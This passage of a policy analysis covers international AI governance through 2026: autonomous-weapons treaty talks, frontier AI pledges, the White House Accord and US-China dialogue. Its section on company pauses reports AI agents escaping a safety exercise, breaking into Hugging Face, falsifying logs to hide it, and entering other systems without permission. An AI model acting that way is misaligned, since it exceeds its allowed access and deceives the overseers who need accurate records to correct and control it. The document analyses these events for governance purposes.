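The new Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but it cannot make the president negotiate. According to Fortune, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI that autumn. He cannot run for another term, so voters can punish only his party.

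### Governments without competitive elections

A treaty on frontier AI would need China, where citizens cannot vote the leadership out but officials still respond to some kinds of pressure. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third of the counties answered an ordinary request. The rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal Communist Party member made no clear difference.

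In China, the threat of collective action matters more than the number of people who hold an opinion. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. This kind of censorship prevents common knowledge, so many Chinese citizens could fear superintelligence without learning how many others did. A campaign that depends on showing that a majority shares this fear would struggle to start.

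Governments may sometimes change national policy in response to protest. In November 2022 people demonstrated in several Chinese cities against strict Covid controls, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. But the controls were expensive and failing to contain a more infectious variant, so the protests may only have hastened the decision.

Public opinion can make foreign policy concessions harder for Chinese leaders. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China about territorial disputes and found that people disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. Respondents also approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out, and of restraint when the government presented it as a path to future success. A Chinese leader could probably make an AI agreement acceptable at home, but the same freedom would help a leader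 who wanted to abandon it.

This difference could affect how far each side trusts the other. In another scenario from the nuclear experiment, British and American participants judged an Indian nuclear strike 13 to 25 points more likely when the Indian public favoured one. Chinese officials might similarly put more faith in an American promise if American voters strongly supported the treaty. Chinese opinion would give the United States little reassurance, because it is hard for the United States to measure and the Chinese public cannot remove a government that cheats. The United States would have to rely more on inspection.

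## Autonomous weapons: the longest campaign for an AI treaty

Activists have been asking governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, far longer than anyone has campaigned for one on frontier AI. Their campaign is therefore the fullest test so far of whether moral objections to AI can lead to international law.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when. A drone isn't autonomous if its pilot chooses every target. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as the guns navies have long had that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down automatically.

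### From a campaign to an agreed text

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Several of these norm entrepreneurs had worked on the land mine ban, and one of the campaign's founders, Jody Williams, had shared a Nobel Peace Prize for that work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed the same year to discuss autonomous weapons. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members can add a protocol for a new kind of weapon, but only by consensus.

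The talks opened in Geneva in 2014 and for years produced little beyond eleven guiding principles, which a group of government experts adopted in 2019. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the consensus rule, which it says India, Israel, Russia and the United States exploited. In 2023 the members told the experts to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This let governments work on the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

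By September 2025, 42 states thought the draft was ready for negotiations. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. Seventy is 36 per cent of the UN's members, slightly above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. But part of the increase came from a group of African states joining together, and all the states counted were agreeing to negotiate, not to give up a weapon.

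The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's statement to the United Nations. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* says the report did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and did not cover the use of AI to choose targets for human approval.

### What 163 votes could not do

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so campaigners also took the issue there. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. Two accounts of these votes by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, show how the requests changed. The 2026 count comes from Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*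 (2026).

| Year | Vote in the First Committee | Main request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | A UN report on governments' views | United Nations |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | Talks in New York open to all states | Stop Killer Robots |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to negotiations | Stop Killer Robots |
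| 2026 | 163 for | Negotiation of an instrument | Anews |

Support stayed about the same as the requests became stronger, which suggests that most governments really want rules. However, these resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by voting for one. The opponents also matter more than their number implies. Russia and India voted against the first resolution, while China and Israel abstained.

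The United States voted for a related resolution on military AI in general in 2024 but against it in 2025, when its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The obvious explanation is the change of president between the two votes.

Governments can also share a norm and still vote against a text that expresses it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet all three voted against a 2025 resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, or to letting the Assembly set rules for their arsenals.

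The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The members never formally adopted an agenda and spent the week in informal talks. After a final night of bargaining, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), the former nuclear inspection official Tariq Rauf says the text avoids the word "negotiate"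 and that Russia insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". HeadTopics reports that the United States had wanted to allow five years instead of two.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The decision goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft an instrument rather than elements of one. Russia and the United States could have refused any further work, and may have agreed to it to avoid blame. But continued talks also suit opponents of a treaty, because they give other governments a reason not to start separate negotiations.

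### Voluntary rules for military AI

Some governments have tried non-binding rules that cover military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. About 60 states endorsed the second summit's plan, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

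The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't require states to give up autonomous weapons. Careful armed forces would do most of what it contains anyway, so it is very shallow cooperation in the terms Downs and colleagues use.

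In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) reviewed 13 sets of AI principles, seven of them about military uses. They judge that norms for military AI are in their "early stages", which corresponds to emergence in the norm life cycle. They report that critics fault both the first REAIM text and the American declaration for failing to define "responsible". A vague standard is easy to endorse, and some states adopt norms for show without changing what they do, which Sweijs and Romansky call norm signalling.

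They argue that norms spread more easily if key states find them acceptable, if outsiders can check compliance, and if someone can enforce them. Military AI does badly on all three, partly for the reasons that led CNAS to recommend limits on specific uses instead of a general ban. Fewer countries signed in A Coruña than in Seoul, which suggests that voluntary norms were losing support by 2026, although the two texts differed.

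### Why the land mine strategy fits badly

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign was unlikely to get a binding treaty because it copied earlier successes too closely. They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

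| Weapon | What campaigners could show people | Where governments made the treaty | Largest military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | One terrible injury, permanent blindness | Inside the convention, by consensus, in 1995 | The United States, Russia and China all joined |
| Anti-personnel mines | Maimed civilians in dozens of countries | Outside the convention, in 1997 | All three stayed out |
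| Cluster munitions | Unexploded bombs that kill years after a war | Outside the convention, in 2008 | All three stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons | Mostly a future danger | No treaty yet | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules |

Campaigners can hold up a mine at a press conference, but autonomy is harder to show because it is a way a weapon behaves, and an army can add it to an existing drone with new software. The phrase "killer robot" gives people something to picture, but it suggests a metal soldier from a film, so they may not recognise the danger in an ordinary drone or missile launcher.

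The campaign also relied heavily on the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer thought this argument could weaken as the technology improved, because a manufacturer could reply that its newest system makes fewer mistakes than people do. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommended that a treaty require human control over the use of force instead of banning a category of weapon, and that campaigners reconsider their choice of forum.

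A rule requiring human control would avoid the problem of defining a robot, but inspectors would still struggle to enforce it. Counting mines in a warehouse is easier than establishing whether an officer considered a particular strike for two minutes or approved it without reading the file.

The ban on blinding lasers offers little reason to expect the same states to give up autonomous weapons that they want. It is the most tempting precedent because it came out of the same convention and governments agreed to it before any army had used the weapons widely. But armies gave up little by accepting it, since they could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, and these didn't depend on blinding people. The case fits the realist view that states give up weapons they don't need.

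### Whether the public is opposed

Public opinion has an unusual legal role in this debate. Under the Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague rules, people in war remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Campaigners therefore cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons may already be unlawful.

Most polls find more opposition than support for autonomous weapons when the question is simple. A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found 55 per cent of Americans opposed. In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries on behalf of the campaign against the weapons, and 61 per cent were opposed while 22 per cent were in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons crossed a moral line. Majorities in the United States and Russia were opposed, although their governments defended the weapons.

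In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz questioned how firm this opposition was. Earlier surveys had asked Americans about the weapons without giving any context, so he ran two experiments that added some. In one, respondents who were told that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became more willing to have the United States develop them. In the other, people became much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops. The nuclear experiments had similar results.

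In a 2018 study of science fiction's political effects, Carpenter and Kevin Young examined where the opposition comes from. Americans who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger when the survey first reminded them of popular culture. Films may have spread the stigma at no cost to the campaign, but people who already distrusted machines may also have chosen to watch such films.

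*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a more recent American experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, found that attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. It found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity made people more likely to oppose them. This is a problem for Rosert and Sauer's advice, because the dignity argument would still apply if the technology improved, but it may not be why most opponents object. If accuracy is their main concern, opposition could fall as the weapons improve.

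These studies don't prove that the campaign failed because the public's views weren't firmly held. Few voters have had to choose between candidates based on their positions on autonomous weapons, so governments have had little reason to find out how firmly people hold their views. The campaign has worked mainly through diplomats and specialists, and it has never drawn mass protests as the nuclear freeze movement did.

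### Norms that armies make by using weapons

Military practice may also set norms before diplomats can agree on them. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that when armed forces design, test and use a weapon in a certain way, the practice comes to seem normal and then appropriate, even if nobody debates it.

Air defence is Bode's main example in later work. Missiles arrive so fast that the operators of a modern defence system may have only seconds to accept or cancel its choice of target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake. Armies kept such systems, and over time a few seconds of supervision became an ordinary form of human control. A treaty that required "human control" without defining it could end up approving this standard.

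The war in Ukraine is pushing in the same direction, because both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives a clear advantage to drones that can finish an attack without it. Typically the pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch, so it is hard to say what the pilot selected and what the software selected. Sweijs and Romansky note that it has been difficult to establish how autonomous the systems used in Ukraine are. According to the activists in WFTV's report, armies have used drones that strike targets independently in a few cases, but not widely.

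In Gaza, the Israeli army has used AI systems such as Lavender to help decide whom to attack. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, while the army said its analysts checked targets independently. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a person approves each attack. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore permit it, even if the approval were a formality.

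Practice doesn't always make a weapon acceptable, though. Armies used gas throughout the second half of the First World War, and the stigma against it grew stronger afterwards. They laid anti-personnel mines for decades before the campaign against them began. Bode and Huelss identify a real danger, but their approach treats what armies do as evidence of what people think is right. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a norm of human control probably still exists, because most governments claim to follow it and seem to expect blame if they admit they don't.

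Ukraine relies on drones as heavily as any country, yet a Ukrainian report citing The Guardian lists it among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine may believe it can keep its drones within the rules. It may also expect Russia to block the protocol, in which case supporting it would not restrict Ukraine's drones.

### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters of the mine ban faced a similar deadlock. In May 1996 the convention's members agreed only to tighten their existing limits on mines. That October Canada invited any willing government to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year, and the treaty was ready on time. After talks on cluster munitions under the convention stalled in 2006, Norway began separate negotiations in 2007, and the resulting treaty opened for signature in December 2008. In both cases, campaigners and medium-sized states got a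 stronger treaty by going ahead without the consent of the largest powers.

The mine ban also affected countries that had not joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. This is some of the best evidence that stigma can restrain a state that has not joined a treaty, although American forces rarely needed mines.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made mines look useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions, which the United States began sending to Ukraine in 2023. More than 150 states remain in the mine ban. But, as realists would predict, neither the norm nor the legal commitment kept members in the treaty once they saw a serious threat from a neighbour outside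 it.

Rauf told Deen that the governments that most want binding rules for autonomous weapons are increasingly prepared to negotiate outside the convention if it remains blocked. He thinks much depends on what the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce. With 163 states in favour of negotiations, a process outside the convention could probably produce a treaty fairly quickly.

The effect of an autonomous weapons treaty is harder to predict than that of the mine ban. Most countries that joined the mine ban could lay mines, so their promises reduced both the mines in use and the number of buyers. The most advanced autonomous weapons come from a smaller group of countries, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably refuse to join. A treaty could still stigmatise the weapons and make it harder for American allies to buy them or fight alongside forces that use them.

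That would require the allies to sign. Germany wants to ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. It says it is ready to negotiate a binding protocol that every member of the convention could accept, but its foreign ministry has not ruled out voluntary rules, according to HeadTopics. Russia can veto anything the convention produces.

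## Frontier AI pledges, open letters and red lines: whether they are leading to agreements

Governments are drafting a text on autonomous weapons but have opened no comparable talks on limiting frontier AI. Efforts to limit frontier AI have so far consisted almost entirely of public appeals, company promises and, since September 2026, a dialogue between the United States and China.

### Four appeals in twelve months

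In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. A red line is a behavior or use of AI that is always prohibited, such as controlling nuclear weapons. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call, including former heads of state and a few senior employees of AI companies. They asked governments to agree on red lines and ways to enforce them by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 no such agreement was close. Chesterman considers the absence of red lines the main gap in global AI governance, especially for systems that people could not control or contain.

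A month after Ressa's speech, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The first signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Tens of thousands of others also signed. The prohibition would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

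The signatories did not all mean the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral. A public statement can leave this difference unresolved, but a treaty would have to specify what evidence of safety would end the ban, and perhaps no evidence would satisfy someone who thinks the project is immoral.

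No government has adopted the prohibition on superintelligence. Miotti (2026) reports in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits, which could go as far as a ban.

The heads of the leading AI companies signed neither appeal, but in July 2026 some of them, along with many of their staff, signed a milder one called *Pacing the Frontier*. It came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

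The employees feared that companies would soon automate AI research, and that competition would keep any single company from slowing down. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wrote in their letter that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads the letter as a request to prepare for coordination later. He supports it and would go somewhat further.

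The request had therefore shrunk from a prohibition to a set of tools by the time the people building AI were willing to sign it. Employees who want to keep their jobs can hardly call for an end to their employer's main project. But the request also fits the advice to develop verification before governments want a treaty.

In early September Pachocki went further under his own name. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers intend.)

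On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, it made three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety.

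Altman and Musk had endorsed the essay as a whole, but the firm commitments covered only admitting the evaluators, which each company could do without waiting for the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that many in the industry thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

### Promising to stop, and stopping

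At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish frameworks setting limits beyond which they would consider risks intolerable. Each made a unilateral promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits. The companies chose their own limits, and nobody could penalise them for ignoring them. By March 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

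Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

If every company followed that rule, a leader six months ahead could pause for three months and still be in front, but if the leader were only one month ahead, no company would pause. The rule would therefore fail to produce a pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect norms without penalties to work this way.

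Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer. In July agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, relaying Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. For two weeks OpenAI paused the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also entered other organisations' systems, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI stopped more of its training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

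Anthropic paused some work six months after giving up its general promise to pause. Accidents seem to have influenced these companies more than written pledges did. But the pauses were short and gave the companies time to repair their own security, rather than giving society time to adapt. OpenAI restarted its largest run within seven weeks of the break-in and began releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

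Companies' disclosures about their own models suggest an emerging norm against careless development. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had accessed outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, these disclosures indicate that the companies expect others to blame them for losing control of a model. The norm doesn't extend to building superintelligence, which OpenAI and others still openly aim to do.

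### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have:

- controls that monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems
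- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

On paper, the Seoul commitments required a company to stop if its controls failed. The accord does not, but it is firmer about outside scrutiny. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured quite different things.

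The AI Responsibility Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this with his June 2026 order, which set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The firm thinks the administration has since moved in the opposite direction.

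On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Campaigners had spent a year trying to associate the word with human extinction, but the US government adopted it as praise for the whole industry. It would not have done so if the word carried a real stigma. The change may make a ban on superintelligence harder to explain, because in official American usage it now sounds like a ban on AI.

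*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a task force to coordinate federal policy adopted its charter in October. Its members met the companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling these official deadlines for a non-binding accord. After two months, the accord had produced a timetable but no public audit.

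### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during their latest round of economic and trade talks, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

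Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's account of the agreement matches the American one on substance. Both describe talks on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing's only comment on Trump's new name for the technology was that it respected the American wording.

The announcement did not say when the channel would start. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The accord contains no such requirement. Unless other American rules supply one, the channel could depend on US companies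 choosing to report embarrassing accidents to Washington, which would then inform Beijing.

In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

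This is close to one of the red lines that Ressa's signatories wanted, and it has a precedent. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally as ensuring "that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but neither Xinhua's wording nor Bessent's limits what anyone may build.

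According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The article is weak evidence for an important agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

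Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centres. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

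### What moved the companies and governments

Each of the likely causes explains part of what happened in 2026.

| Possible cause | What it helps to explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent break-ins | Why the pauses and the accord came soon after July | Why the accord is voluntary |
| Pressure from employees | Why executives began to speak openly about slowing down | Why Washington did not act on the employees' request |
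| Commercial interest | Why companies preferred a joint brake to stopping alone | Why OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to sell |
| Fear of stricter law | Why companies accepted a mild accord | Why many of their leaders asked for tools to slow them down |
| Public alarm | Why Trump signed something five weeks before the midterm elections | Why the steps came in 2026, when most Americans had wanted slower AI since 2023 |

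The break-ins best explain the timing. They also fit the content, since the accord tells companies to stop their models from hacking, and the channel with China is meant for incidents. The employees' letter fits this explanation less well, because its main subject was automated research, which worried many AI researchers long before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

The companies feared government because it had recently restricted their models. Fortune (2026) reports that, by the time of the letter, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Fortune suggests that the letter's careful, slightly vague wording may reflect this. Such restrictions also give a company good reason to prefer an accord under which it hires its own auditor.

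Commercial motives are hard to tell apart from sincere ones. A frightened company and a merely self-interested one would both ask for a joint slowdown, because it would hurt each of them less than pausing alone. Willison notes that shortly before the letter appeared, Anthropic had also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it improved safety. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of real concern, because OpenAI gave something up. But the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in OpenAI's own tests, and after the summer's incidents a faulty release could have hurt the company even more.

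The employees' influence is equally difficult to isolate. Their chief executives signed the same letter asking the government to act, so nobody can tell who persuaded whom.

The evidence that public alarm contributed to the accord is circumstantial. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as a hoax in mid-September and signed the accord two weeks later. He is unlikely to have changed his mind about the danger in that time, but an election was coming and voters were angry about data centres. Signing an accord that required him to give up nothing would have been a sensible response. Confirming this would take internal papers like those that show Eisenhower and Dulles complaining about public opinion on nuclear weapons, and none are available.

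The record on China fits the realist account well. Public opinion has no visible part in the dialogue, which grew out of trade talks between two leaders who wanted to show progress. An incident channel serves both governments without weakening either one's position in the race, and the tighter chip controls suggest that the United States still put staying ahead first.

### Whether pledges prepare law or displace it

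Critics of voluntary pledges worry that they take the place of binding rules. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the White House accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The accord may also reduce public demand for a law, as Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model predicts. Pledges make it easier for technology companies to accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal, as Chesterman observes they increasingly do.

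Defenders can point to the accord's text, which says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Companies that have hired auditors and written standards will also find it easier to accept a law requiring both, and legislators will be able to see what works.

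In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would let independent experts test their models before release. The promise helped prepare a binding rule. Three months later Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Because the rule was an executive order, the next president could revoke it, and Trump did so in January 2025. By September 2026 the White House was collecting promises again.

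The Seoul commitments had a more lasting effect. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as companies had promised in Seoul, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. Anthropic supported the California bill, arguing in part that leading companies already did most of what it required. But neither state wrote into law the companies' promise not to develop a model whose risks they can't control.

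Pledges seem to prepare the way for laws, mainly on the points that companies find easy to accept. In the terms Downs and colleagues use, the resulting laws are shallow, and a rule that forced a company to stop would be much deeper. The company that had most explicitly promised to do this withdrew its promise when competition made it hard to keep, so legislators have no working example to copy.

The accord would help an international agreement most by producing a common test. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and if they settle on a method that outsiders can repeat, negotiators could later build it into a treaty. Private reports from auditors whom American companies chose and paid would do little to reassure a Chinese official. The standards due in January will give some idea of whether to expect a repeatable test or private reports, though the White House calls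 them "minimum internal standards", which does not suggest that they will be published.

### Banning something that does not exist

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks none of this is enough. In a June 2026 essay, he argues that safety tests and export controls treat AI as a dangerous tool, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own aims and could overpower any country's security forces. He doesn't expect a technical solution in time, because research on controlling AI lags far behind research on making it more capable. Even if one developer found a solution, a less careful company or country could go ahead without it.

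He therefore wants the United States to ban the development of superintelligence at home and negotiate an international prohibition. He thinks other countries could verify one because advanced AI needs so much industry:

- TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips.
- ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines for printing them.
- Most of the leading designs come from the American company Nvidia.
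- The data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite pictures.

Members of the agreement would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence against any outsider who tried to build superintelligence.

Miotti wants officials to recognise a threat to national security, and doesn't ask anyone to stigmatise AI researchers. He argues that no country has an interest in a technology that might destroy it. His position is closer to the realists' than to Geoffrey Miller's, but it has the same problem as Miller's answer about China, because a government that thinks disaster unlikely may still want to develop the technology first.

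Miotti's nuclear precedent is weaker than he suggests. He notes that people also doubted non-proliferation could work, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that record began long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty also let five countries keep their bombs, whereas Miotti is asking the leading powers to renounce a weapon they are still racing to build.

The news site Improve the News carries a short response opposing calls for a pause. According to this response, real AI systems have already disproved the premises behind the fear of doom, developers need hands-on experience to build defences against misuse, and "Regulating what hasn't been built yet is backwards thinking."

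The first of these claims looks weaker after July 2026, when AI agents escaped an exercise, broke into a website and concealed what they had done, although this was far less serious than ending humanity. The argument about experience is stronger. Companies learned how their agents behave by running them, so a ban on all such work would also stop the learning. How much learning a ban would stop depends on what governments prohibited.

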